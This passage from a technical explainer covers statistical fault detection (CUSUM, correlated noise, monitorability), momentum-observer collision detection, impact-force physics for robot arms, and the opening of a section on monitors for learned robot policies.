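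The filter prevents the false reading but also removes the real vibration, so the record no longer shows that anything is wrong with the gear. It flattens short pulses too. A 40-newton force that lasts 10 milliseconds becomes a single reading of 20 newtons in a 20-millisecond average, or two readings of 10 newtons if it is split evenly between two intervals. Those two readings would both fall below the 15-newton threshold that Škerlj and Haddadin used. Storing the highest and lowest values in each interval along with the average would preserve the peak and take three numbers instead of twenty.

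### How much evidence an alarm needs

Even with every sample available, a monitor has to separate a fault from noise. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the average of a noisy signal rises by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 samples. The change was too small to see in a plot of the data, but a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test raised an alarm 60 samples after it happened. A lower threshold would have detected the change sooner but caused a false alarm at sample 112.

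The test adds up evidence from one sample to the next. Measure the signal x in standard deviations of its noise, and suppose that the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) and independent from sample to sample. The signal averages zero when all is well and δ after a fault. The evidence in one sample is the logarithm of how much more probable that value is with the fault than without it:

$$\ell(x) = \delta x - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

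This averages −δ²/2 before the fault and +δ²/2 after it. A running total would therefore drift downward for as long as the robot was healthy, and a later fault would first have to make up the lost ground. CUSUM avoids this by never letting the total W fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. To see how b controls false alarms, consider a second quantity, R, which starts at zero and follows the rule

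$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(x_n)}$$

While the robot is healthy, the factor $e^{\ell(x_n)}$ averages 1, so R grows by an average of one per sample. R is at least $e^{W}$ whenever W is above zero, so when W reaches b, R is at least $e^b$. Reaching b therefore takes at least $e^b$ samples on average. A designer who wants an average of at least γ samples between false alarms can set b to log γ (the natural logarithm).

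After a fault, W climbs by an average of δ²/2 per sample, so it reaches the threshold after about

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{\delta^2/2}$$

samples. No other test can do much better. Xie and colleagues credit Lorden with proving that, when false alarms are rare, this is also approximately the lower limit on the worst-case average delay of any test. Lai later extended the result to a less pessimistic measure of delay and to correlated data, part of a body of work that Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, review. The divisor is the information per sample. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to errors in text from language models, explains the bound as a budget: the permitted rate of false alarms determines how much evidence the test must collect, and each sample supplies a certain amount.

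At 1 kHz, one false alarm a day means 86.4 million samples between false alarms, a number whose natural logarithm is 18.3. The table also shows the delays for one false alarm a year.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Information per sample | Delay, one false alarm a day | Delay, one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.15 s | 0.19 s |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3.7 s | 4.8 s |
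| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 6 minutes | 8 minutes |

If the noise in a torque estimate has a standard deviation of 1 newton-metre, the second row describes a lasting error of half a newton-metre. Reducing false alarms from one a day to one a year lengthens the delay by only about a third, whereas halving the size of the fault quadruples it. Watching more signals also adds little delay. A robot with 22 actuators and a separate test on each would have 22 false alarms a day, but raising every threshold by log 22, or 3.1, brings this back to one and lengthens the delay by 17%.

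The formula also gives the smallest shift that a monitor can detect within a given time. For an alarm within 250 milliseconds, the fastest average human reaction in the stopping experiments, the shift must be about 0.4 standard deviations. For an alarm within the first 10 milliseconds of an impact, it must be nearly two, though the approximation is rough for so few samples. The fault must also last long enough for the evidence to reach the threshold of 18.3 units. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations that ends after one second supplies an average of only 5.

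A company may care more about the chance of any false alarm during a working day than about the average time between false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) gives a lower bound on detection delay for this case. For an eight-hour shift at 1 kHz, with a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of exceeding the stated delay, the bound for a fault of half a standard deviation is about 0.09 seconds. This is the same order of magnitude as the 0.15 seconds in the table, but an actual test may take longer than the bound.

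### The cost of judging each sample separately

Many monitors compare each sample with a limit and keep no record of earlier samples. At 1 kHz, such a monitor checks 3.6 million samples an hour, so even a false-alarm probability of one in a million per sample produces an average of 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 86 a day.

To keep false alarms to one a day, a test that checks each sample on its own, known as a Shewhart chart, needs a limit 5.6 standard deviations above normal. A fault that shifts the signal by half a standard deviation would then go unnoticed for an average of an hour and a half, while CUSUM would detect it in 0.15 seconds. The Shewhart chart is better for sudden, large changes. A jump of eight standard deviations crosses its limit at once in 99% of cases, but a CUSUM tuned to half a standard deviation needs about five samples to react. Xie and colleagues note that the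 Shewhart chart is the best test for catching a change at the moment it happens. Both tests take very little computation, so a robot can run them together.

One weakness of CUSUM is that the designer must choose the shift size δ in advance. If δ is 0.5 but the real shift is 0.1, the total still drifts downward after the fault, and an alarm takes more than 20 minutes on average instead of 3.7 seconds. A monitor can avoid this by finding the best-fitting shift at every step, but this version generally has no simple update rule, so in practice it uses only a limited window of recent samples.

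Detection delay also depends on how the log stores its data. If the log keeps only every twentieth sample of the 1 kHz stream, the delay for a shift of 0.5 rises from 0.15 to 2.4 seconds, because 95% of the samples are discarded. If it instead stores the average of each block of twenty samples, the noise shrinks and the test detects the shift about as quickly as it would with the full stream.

### Correlated and irregular noise

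The table underestimates the delays, mainly because the noise in a robot's signals is seldom independent. Friction, temperature and errors in the robot's model change slowly, so two residuals (differences between measured and predicted signals) a millisecond apart tend to be similar. A thousand such samples contain much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, give the size of this effect for a common model in which each sample's noise carries over a fraction ρ of the previous sample's. The variance of a long average grows by the factor

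$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is 19 when ρ is 0.9. The 1,000 samples a second are then worth only about 53 independent ones. The delay for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations rises from 0.15 to 2.8 seconds, and for a shift of 0.01 it rises from six minutes to almost two hours. Sampling even faster would bring little improvement, because the additional samples would be still more alike.

If a designer overlooks the correlation and uses the threshold from the table when ρ is 0.9, the CUSUM for a shift of 0.5 would raise several false alarms a second instead of one a day. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, report that many earlier studies found that applying tests for independent data to correlated data gave seriously misleading results.

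The usual remedy is to subtract the predictable part of each sample, ρ times the previous one, and test what remains. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that this reduces detecting a change in the average to the same problem as with independent samples. The subtraction restores the intended rate of false alarms but not the lost evidence, because it also removes nine tenths of a lasting shift. A sudden jump, however, stands out 2.3 times as clearly in the first sample after it occurs as it did without the subtraction. Correlated noise therefore hides slow or small faults much more than abrupt ones.

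Noise with more extreme values than the bell curve predicts also causes false alarms. When Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated such noise, using Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, their test raised more false alarms, mostly where it had only a few samples to average. A test on single samples does no averaging, so it is affected far more. With this noise, the limit of 5.6 standard deviations would produce a false alarm every two or three seconds.

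Engineers can set the threshold from recordings of normal operation, for instance by conformal calibration, instead of relying on a formula. This takes a lot of recordings. An hour without a false alarm shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below three an hour, or 72 a day. To show that it is below one a day, they would need three days without a false alarm.

### Faults that leave no trace

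If a fault doesn't affect anything the monitor measures, the information per sample is zero and the detection delay is infinite. *Non-linear estimation is easy* (2007) defines a fault as detectable if and only if it influences the measured output.

For example, suppose that the encoder (angle sensor) in a robot's elbow slips and reads 2 degrees too high. The control loop moves the elbow until the reading matches the target, so the record shows perfect tracking while the joint is 2 degrees off. With a half-metre forearm, the hand is 17 millimetres out of place. If θ is the true angle and b the error, the encoder's reading is

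$$y_1 = \theta + b$$

A healthy encoder on an elbow bent 2 degrees further would give the same reading. No calculation on $y_1$ alone can distinguish the two cases, even with perfect samples and unlimited time.

A second encoder on the other side of the gearing reads

$$y_2 = \theta \qquad\text{so that}\qquad y_1 - y_2 = b$$

Subtracting one encoder's reading from the other's cancels out the true angle and leaves only the error. If each encoder has noise of 0.1 degrees, the difference has noise of 0.14 degrees, and an error of 2 degrees is obvious in a single sample. The difference doesn't show which encoder is wrong, and finding that out requires a third source of information. The encoders also have to be independent, so that the same cause cannot disturb both. If heat makes both read 2 degrees too high, the difference is zero and the monitor misses the error.

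A physical model of the robot can sometimes replace the second sensor. The torque needed to hold up a forearm depends on its true angle, so the motor current gives some indication of that angle. However, a fault that is easy to detect in one posture can be almost undetectable in another. For a two-kilogram forearm whose centre of mass is 25 centimetres from the elbow, an error of 2 degrees changes the holding torque by 0.17 newton-metres when the forearm hangs straight down, but by only 0.003 newton-metres when it is horizontal.

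### How feedback hides faults

Feedback control corrects errors whatever their cause, including errors from faults. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013), which tested fault detectors on a laboratory model helicopter, notes that feedback generally weakens a fault's effect and so makes the fault harder to detect.

For example, when a robot motor loses 10% of its power, the arm sags a little at first. The controller measures the gap and raises its command by about 11%, which restores the original torque and returns the arm to its position. Someone watching the arm or a log of its joint angles will then see almost nothing wrong, but the command will be higher than the arm's posture normally requires. The fault becomes visible in the movement only when the motor reaches its maximum, possibly under a heavy load, and cannot compensate further.

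*Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)*, a set of lecture slides by De Luca, describes a test on a real two-link arm, a small one sampled every millisecond. While a controller held the first joint at 30 degrees, the joint's motor lost 10% of its power for 0.3 seconds. De Luca remarks that the fault seems "unobservable" in the plots of joint position and commanded torque, but it appeared in a residual that compared the commanded torque with the robot's momentum. The motor's electrical noise also disturbed this residual, so the monitor declared a fault only after the residual had stayed above its threshold for 0.02 seconds.

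Even a fault that stops a motor entirely may not stand out. In one of De Luca's simulations, a two-joint arm swung under gravity without feedback. The first joint received no torque for five seconds, and the second received none for six. Neither fault was clearly visible in the joint angles, but the residuals reproduced the missing torques.

A robot's sensors also limit how many faults a monitor can tell apart. According to De Luca, a mechanical system with n joints allows at most n faults to be both detected and attributed to the right component. A two-joint arm with two motors and a two-axis force sensor has four components that could fail. If any combination of them can fail at once, the monitor cannot always identify which did, but if only one fails at a time, additional logic can identify it.

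Some faults are visible only briefly. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) distinguishes faults that affect the residual for as long as they last from those that affect it only during a short transient. The slipped encoder could be the second kind. The arm jerks by 2 degrees as the controller corrects the false reading, then everything looks normal. A 50 Hz log may contain a few samples from the jerk, but a monitor that starts a minute later would miss it. Waiting longer doesn't help, because no more evidence accumulates after the transient ends.

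*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) formally defines a disturbance as undetectable if the measured outputs match those of some undisturbed run. This definition covers deliberately disguised signals as well as genuine failures.

### Testing a component to expose its faults

A fault may also stay hidden because the robot isn't using the faulty part. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) describes a system with two inputs, the second of which works at half strength. If the controller never uses the second input, the faulty system always produces the same measurements as a healthy one. Similarly, if a robot hasn't needed its emergency brake all month, that month's measurements may not show whether the brake works.

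Kong and colleagues measure how well a monitor can distinguish the true fault from the alternatives. For each alternative, they take the difference between the measurements it predicts and those the true fault predicts, divide by the uncertainty, square the result and average it over time. The smallest of these averages is their measure, diagnosability. When the noise is Gaussian and equally large in each case, diagnosability is twice the information per sample in the delay formula. It is zero in the example with the unused input.

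The remedy is to use the component deliberately, as a driver might tap the brakes to check them. In simulations of a water-tank system and a Mars satellite, Kong and colleagues found that well-chosen test commands led to fewer wrong diagnoses and shorter delays than passive observation. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) describes a simulated system under feedback control that could not be reliably diagnosed without an added test signal. With a small test signal, the method found the correct fault after 400 time steps.

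*Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (Münster, Brøndt and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to cases where the changed parameter is unknown. The method chooses the input that makes the least detectable candidate fault as detectable as possible, within a limit on the input's size. In a simulation of a simple mechanical system, it detected faults better than passive monitoring.

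These results come from simulations. There is less freedom to experiment with a robot near people, because a test signal strong enough to reveal a weak motor also moves the arm. Running such tests before a shift or behind a barrier makes sense, but they won't detect faults that develop later in the day.

### What a finite record can settle

Even without gaps, noise or missing sensors, some claims about a robot would remain undecided, because a record always ends while the robot may go on running. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) classify claims by whether a finite record can settle them. They checked all their proofs by computer. At any moment, a monitor can report that a claim is true, false or not yet decided.

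| Claim about the robot | Can a record prove it false? | Can a record prove it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The elbow torque never exceeds 50 newton-metres | Yes | No |
| The gripper eventually releases the part | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually stops after every stop request | No | No |
| The robot stops within 200 ms of every stop request | Yes | No |
| The torque stays below 50 newton-metres for the first hour | Yes | Yes |

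The first claim is a safety property, meaning that one violation refutes it for good, but a clean record can't confirm it because a violation could still come later. The second is what Amjad and colleagues call a guarantee property, which one observation can confirm for good but no finite record can refute. No monitor can ever judge the third, although it sounds like a reasonable safety requirement. If the robot hasn't stopped after a minute, it might still stop later, and if it has obeyed every request so far, it might ignore the next one. Adding a deadline, as in the fourth claim, makes violations detectable. A requirement for a robot should therefore state a time limit wherever it would otherwise say "eventually".

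A claim can also become undecidable partway through. For example, a robot might be required either to pass its self-test at start-up or to keep recalibrating itself forever. If it passes, the requirement is permanently met. If it fails, no later record can show whether the requirement is met, because the latest recalibration might or might not be the last.

Other claims concern several runs, such as the claim that the arm brakes in the same way whichever operator sends the command. A record of one run can't refute such a claim. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) shows that some properties that can't be checked from one execution can be checked from two, and *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) treats a whole set of records as one observation. Keeping the logs of earlier runs therefore makes it possible to test some claims that can't be tested on a single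 run.

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out that any sufficiently expressive language for writing requirements can express some that no monitor can check. The stronger the guarantees a monitor must give, the fewer requirements it can cover. If a monitor only has to be sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong, every requirement qualifies, because a monitor that never gives a verdict never gives a wrong one. A manufacturer's assurance that a monitor is sound therefore means little unless the manufacturer also specifies which violations the monitor must report.

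These classifications assume that the monitor receives every state of the system, but a sampled record omits whatever happened between samples. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (2009) proves that verdicts on samples hold for the time between them only under an assumption about how fast the signal changes. Suppose a contact force can rise or fall by at most 8,000 newtons per second. If two consecutive samples at 50 Hz both read 5 newtons, the force could have peaked at 85 newtons between them. At 1 kHz, it could have reached no more than 9 newtons.

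## Laboratory tests of contact and fault detection from joint signals

Most robot arms have no touch sensors along most of their length, but they can detect contact from signals they already measure for control. A push changes how a joint moves for a given motor torque, so software that has the arm's masses and dimensions can detect the push. The usual tool for this is the momentum observer, which De Luca and Mattone published in 2003 as a way to detect failed actuators and applied to collisions in 2005. In *Robot Collisions* (2017), Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer compared it with the alternatives and judged it the best choice for detecting a collision, locating it and estimating its strength. KUKA and Franka have built it into commercial arms.

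### How the momentum observer works

The method starts from the equation of motion, which balances the torques at every joint:

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F = \tau_m + \tau_{ext}$$

Here q is the list of joint angles, and each dot over a symbol denotes a rate of change. M is the arm's inertia, C accounts for the forces that moving links exert on one another, g is the torque due to gravity, τ_F is friction, τ_m is the motor torque and τ_ext is the torque from outside contact. With accurate values for all the other terms, software could solve for τ_ext.

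Acceleration is difficult to calculate accurately because encoders measure only angles. Suppose an encoder has a resolution of 0.1 degrees and reports 500 times a second. If its reading flickers by one step, the calculated speed jumps by 50 degrees per second and the calculated acceleration by 25,000 degrees per second squared. For a forearm with an inertia of 0.2 kg·m², the calculated torque is then wrong by 87 newton-metres.

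The momentum observer needs only the speed. It uses the generalized momentum, which is inertia times joint velocity:

$$p = M(q)\,\dot q$$

Differentiating p, substituting the equation of motion and using the identity $\dot M = C + C^T$ gives

$$\dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{ext} - \tau_F + C^T\dot q - g$$

The software keeps a running prediction of the momentum, $\hat p$, from the terms it can calculate. The residual r is the gap between the actual and predicted momentum, multiplied by a gain K, and the software also feeds it back into the prediction:

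$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau_m + C^T\dot q - g + r, \qquad r = K\,(p - \hat p)$$

Leaving friction aside for the moment, subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\dot r = K\,(\tau_{ext} - r)$$

After a steady push begins, the residual rises toward the external torque and levels off, following $r(t) = \tau_{ext}(1 - e^{-Kt})$. It reaches 63% of the external torque after 1/K seconds.

Suppose the same forearm is at rest in a horizontal plane with its motor off. Someone pushes it with 20 newtons, half a metre from the elbow, which produces a torque of 10 newton-metres. After one millisecond, the forearm has a momentum of 0.01 newton-metre-seconds, where the model predicts none. With a gain of 50 per second, the residual is 0.5 newton-metres. The residual keeps growing, and an alarm with a threshold of 4 newton-metres goes off 10 milliseconds after the push begins.

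| Gain (per second) | Lag (1/K) | Residual after 10 ms | Time to reach 4 N·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 ms | 2.2 N·m | 20 ms |
| 50 | 20 ms | 3.9 N·m | 10 ms |
| 75 | 13 ms | 5.3 N·m | 7 ms |
| 500 | 2 ms | 9.9 N·m | 1 ms |

If the push lasted only 10 milliseconds, a monitor with a gain of 25 or 50 per second would miss it. A higher gain would fix that but would also amplify noise. At a gain of 50, one flicker of the encoder moves the residual by 8.7 newton-metres before any filtering. At 500, it moves it by 87 newton-metres, which is no better than calculating the acceleration.

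Each joint has its own residual, which helps to locate a contact. A force on the fourth link of an arm can load only the first four joints, so the contact is on the link after the last joint whose residual exceeds its threshold. Haddadin and colleagues tested this on a moving seven-joint arm by having a person block the fourth link with a hand. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, which correctly identified the link. Those at joints 1 and 3 did not, because the force did not act to turn these joints. A force that turns none of the joints, such as a push along a fully stretched arm toward its base, does not change any residual, however strong it is.

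### How friction and model errors raise the threshold

Friction, an incorrect mass value, a delayed measurement and a dragging cable enter the equation in the same place as a push, so the residual on a real robot follows the sum of all these effects. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) describes a Franka arm that moved in a circle without touching anything. The observer performed well in simulation, but on the real arm its output varied strongly with posture.

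Haddadin and colleagues recommend recording the residual over a long, varied set of contact-free movements and setting the threshold a little above the largest value. The monitor then raises few false alarms, though usually with more misses and slower detection. On their arm, they set each threshold at 5% of the joint's maximum torque and had no false alarms anywhere in its workspace. At the elbow, this threshold was 4 newton-metres, so a force half a metre away had to exceed 8 newtons to trigger that joint's alarm.

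That arm has torque sensors on the output side of its gearboxes, where most of the friction does not affect their readings. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, built low-cost sensors of this kind from strain gauges and combined them with a force sensor at the base of a small two-joint rig. Their force estimates were within 0.2 newtons of the true value. Many cheaper robots have no such sensors and either estimate torque from the motor current or use the commanded torque as the estimate.

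Statistics can partly replace the sensors that low-cost arms lack. In *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling* (2025), Shao, Singh and colleagues tested this on a four-joint arm built at Amazon. They ran the arm through a 20-second contact-free trajectory and recorded each joint's speed and momentum residual. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a sum of overlapping bell curves, to the data. The monitor raises an alarm when a combination of speed and residual would be improbable without contact. Unlike with a fixed threshold, a residual that is normal at one speed can therefore trigger an alarm at another.

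In a one-minute test, the team struck the moving arm with a hand-held force sensor, using forces of 2 to 20 newtons for 0.2 to 4 seconds. They tuned every method to be in alarm for 90% of the contact time. At that setting, the plain momentum observer gave false alarms for 17% of the time without contact. Subtracting a standard friction formula reduced this to 14%, and the mixture model reduced it to 7%. Even 7% means about four minutes of false alarm per hour of contact-free motion, and the percentages are rough because the test was so short. Shao and colleagues accept that such rates may be too high for some uses, and note that wear, or an object attached to a link, would require retraining.

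*CoPRE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the physical model with a neural network trained on contact-free motion to predict each joint's torque. It treats the difference between the measured and predicted torque, called the residual, as evidence of contact. Contact also changes the measurements the network receives, so the network may predict the contact torque and cancel the residual. CoPRE therefore withholds the latest few measurements from the network. It also gives less weight to joints with erratic residuals.

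The team had the right arm of a Unitree G1 push each of five stacks of books nine times, at 2 to 6 cm/s. The stacks weighed 0.3 to 1.6 kilograms. The table shows the percentage of pushes that each method detected within half a second.

| Force needed to slide the stack | CoPRE | Physical model | Earlier neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 N | 56% | 22% | 0% |
| 2.5 N | 85% | 22% | 19% |
| 3.5 N | 85% | 56% | 0% |
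| 4.5 N | 85% | 44% | 26% |
| 5.5 N | 100% | 67% | 37% |
| All stacks | 82% | 42% | 16% |

CoPRE passed 90% only with the heaviest stack. The team measured the sliding forces separately, so the force at the moment of the alarm may not have been 5.5 newtons. The physical model in this comparison estimates accelerations, so the results do not show how CoPRE would compare with a momentum observer.

Half a second is also a generous time limit for an alarm. When Zhu and colleagues counted only alarms within a quarter of a second, CoPRE's detection rate fell to 57%, and within a tenth of a second it was 21%. At the original setting, CoPRE's false alarms took up 1.4% of the time during new contact-free runs of the pushing motion. A stricter threshold cut this to 0.3% but also lowered the detection rate from 82% to 59%.

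On a second arm, the ARX L5, CoPRE detected 74% of the pushes and the other two methods detected none. The neural baseline failed because of its threshold. When the team calibrated it on the pushing motion alone, it detected every push of the heaviest stack. Adding more varied contact-free motion to the calibration raised the threshold needed to avoid false alarms to about two and a half times its earlier value, and the baseline no longer detected any pushes. CoPRE's threshold barely changed. It raised no false alarms during calibration but was in false alarm 3.3% of the time on new varied motion, so a threshold set on one collection of movements may not hold for another.

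### Distinguishing a push from a failing motor

The momentum observer works equally well for actuator faults, because a missing motor torque affects the equation in the same way as an outside torque. De Luca's laboratory arm has no motor at its second joint, so the controller could mimic a total motor failure by commanding a constant 0.05 newton-metres at that joint. In a simulation with a failed motor at the second joint and added noise at the first, each residual responded only to the problem at its own joint.

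A drawback of this versatility is that a weak motor and a person resisting the joint can produce the same residual. If a motor that should supply 20 newton-metres delivers only 18, the residual settles at the same value as if someone were resisting the joint with 2 newton-metres. Confusing the two could be dangerous, because the robot may go limp and let its load sink if it treats a weak motor as a person, or press harder if it treats a person as a weak motor.

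The pattern across joints gives some indication of whether the cause is a fault or contact, since a bad motor disturbs one residual and a push on the hand usually disturbs several. It is not conclusive, because some pushes load only one joint. A torque sensor between the gearbox and the link provides better evidence. Haddadin and colleagues explain that software can then calculate one residual for the links, which responds to contact, and another for the motor, which responds to friction and would also reveal lost motor torque.

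### How soon the alarm comes

Haddadin and colleagues simulated a stretched arm striking a person's head at 2 m/s and concluded that almost immediate detection would require a gain of at least 500 per second. On the real arm, noise, model errors and communication delays limited them to gains between 25 and 75. They drove that arm into the forehead of a crash-test dummy at the same speed. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the alarm came about 5 milliseconds after the force began to rise. Part of this delay arose because the arm's slightly flexible joints passed the blow on to the sensors late. The alarm still came sooner than in the forearm example because a hard blow produces far more torque than a 20-newton push, so the torque crosses the threshold earlier.

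Humanoids are not bolted to the floor, so a momentum observer also needs the speed of the whole body, which it has to reconstruct from the leg joints. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Hold Before You Step*, instead measured the acceleration of a Unitree G1's pelvis with its built-in motion sensor. On logs of 55 simulated pushes of 30 to 70 newtons, their estimator detected the push after 32 milliseconds on average, compared with 70 milliseconds for two momentum observers. An alarm required the estimated force to exceed 25 newtons on two consecutive samples, 5 milliseconds apart.

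They also tested the estimator on a real G1 by pushing it 71 times by hand through a load cell, which measures force directly. The new estimate reached half of its final value 29 milliseconds after the load cell did, compared with 57 milliseconds for the standard momentum observer. The ranking therefore holds on hardware. However, these pushes were gentler, at 16 to 45 newtons, and this delay is not the same measure as the time to an alarm.

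The faster estimator was also more prone to false alarms. When the real robot moved its arms and nobody touched it, the estimated force typically peaked at 43 newtons, well above the 25-newton alarm level. Heavier filtering lowered the peak to 16 newtons, slightly below the momentum observer's 18, but raised the delay after a push to 55 milliseconds. This removed most of the speed advantage over the momentum observer, whose delay in the same sessions was 66 milliseconds.

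Kim and colleagues calculated that each 10 milliseconds of delay reduces by about 3.7% the largest push the G1 humanoid can withstand without taking a step. Their simulations agreed for the first tens of milliseconds. In 80 simulated runs with the same controller, the robot withstood the pushes without stepping 30 times with the new estimator and 10 times with a momentum observer. The researchers could not confirm the effect of delay on the real robot because hand pushes varied too much.

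### Why feedback cannot lower the first peak

Škerlj and Haddadin divide a collision into four phases. Before contact, the robot can slow down or change its posture. The impact lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. If the body part cannot move away, a slower phase of pressing or clamping follows. The robot then has to recover. They write that feedback cannot reduce the peak force of the impact phase, and cite *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2008), which reports collision experiments with a lightweight arm.

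Even an alarm with no delay would leave most of the arm's speed in place when the force peaks, because the motors cannot stop the arm that quickly. In Haddadin's simulated head impact, the arm's links had an effective mass of about 4 kilograms at the point of contact. Stopping 4 kilograms from 2 m/s within 5 milliseconds takes 1,600 newtons. The arm's strongest joints are limited to 180 newton-metres, or 180 newtons at a distance of one metre, and the motors also have to overcome their own inertia. *Reacting to Contact* (2022) models the controller as still driving the robot at its original speed until the sensors register the contact, so in practice the motors may be making the impact slightly worse when the force peaks.

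A simple formula gives the size of the peak. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them:

$$F_{max} = v\sqrt{k\,\mu}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}$$

Here v is the speed at impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) uses this relation, which comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. The relation has no term for detection delay, motor strength or the supervisor.

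For a simulated impact with a 4.5-kilogram head and a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the formula gives a peak force of 920 newtons after about 7 milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues obtained about 500 newtons from their more detailed model, so the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting the force of a particular blow.

### What a fast reflex can still do

A quick reaction helps in the clamping phase because that phase can last as long as the robot keeps pushing. Škerlj and Haddadin's reflex controller loads every control program into memory before the robot starts, so it can switch programs just by redirecting a pointer, the variable that records which program is active. In 100 trials, the slowest switch took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

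The controller offers five reflexes. The arm can freeze, yield in the direction of the push, pull back its joints, pull back its hand while keeping it level, or support only its own weight. Freezing is the simplest but may not be the safest, because an arm that stops against somebody can keep them trapped.

The contact force took 122 milliseconds to subside, as mentioned earlier, in 30 collisions with a rigid surface at 9 to 26 cm/s. Switching between control programs accounted for almost none of that time. If the standard software's 210-millisecond delay were added, a trapped hand would be under pressure for about a third of a second. These results apply to slow collisions between a torque-sensing arm and a hard surface. The experiments did not involve people or soft objects, and a cheaper arm would first need time to detect the contact.

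The same reflexes can prevent some events that build up more slowly than an impact. In 70 trials, Škerlj and Haddadin drove single joints toward their mechanical limits at up to 75% of maximum speed. The controller intervened 0.2 radians before the limit, and the joint travelled another 0.08 radians on average, never reaching the limit. The margin was large enough because the team had allowed for the stopping distance. A heavier load or a higher speed would need a larger margin.

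### What mass and speed must settle beforehand

The robot's speed and effective mass have to keep the first peak tolerable even if the alarm never sounds. Speed is the more reliable control because halving it halves the peak in every case the formula covers, whereas the benefit of a lighter arm depends on what it hits. The review *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes two extremes, a robot much heavier than the body part and one much lighter.

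Suppose a designer cuts a robot's effective mass from 20 to 10 kilograms. If the robot strikes a free hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, the peak force falls by little more than 1%, because the hand recoils and its small mass determines the force. If the hand is resting on a table, the peak force falls by 29%, because the hand cannot recoil and behaves like a very large mass.

Padding also works without an alarm. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares a soft robot skin to an airbag, which spreads the impact over a longer time. In the formula, cutting the combined stiffness of skin and body to a quarter halves the peak force and doubles the time taken to reach it.

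Some evidence suggests that a light arm moving at moderate speed is safe in a simple collision. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, reports that simulations of blunt impacts at 1 m/s with a DLR lightweight arm predicted no significant injury by the standard criteria for the head and chest. Because the impacts were blunt and the simulated person was free to recoil, the result does not extend to an arm holding a knife or to someone against a wall.

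An object in the gripper also adds to the arm's effective mass. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* uses a common approximation, in which the effective mass is the payload plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts therefore has an effective mass of 8 kilograms when empty and 12 when it carries a 4-kilogram pan. With the pan, it has to move 18% more slowly to keep the peak force on a hand against a table the same. The controller must make this reduction in speed when the arm picks up the pan, because the force may peak before the controller can detect the contact from a residual.

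## Benchmark tests of monitors for learned robot policies

Joint signals can look normal while a robot reaches for the wrong cup. Such mistakes come from the policy, so researchers have built monitors that check the policy's inputs, internal computations and proposed actions for signs of them. In simulation, the best of these monitors give a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about nine times out of ten. However, almost all the failures in these tests are failed tasks, so the tests rarely cover faults that still let a robot finish its task, as a seized joint can.

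### Action chunks and where a monitor can attach

A large VLA is too slow to calculate each action separately, so it produces a chunk, a sequence of actions for the next several control steps. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy produces another. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes chunking as the standard way to connect a slow policy to fast control. The robot responds poorly to disturbances during a long chunk, but short chunks can make it jerk at the transitions between them.

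Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One control step in LIBERO lasts 50 milliseconds, according to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026). In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two VLAs execute eight actions per chunk, so each policy received a new camera image only every 0.4 seconds. Each action was seven numbers: three for the hand's displacement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. A lower layer of control, not the policy, had to supply the torques.

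A monitor can examine such a policy's inputs (camera images, joint readings and the instruction), its activations (the numbers passed between the network's layers) or its proposed actions.

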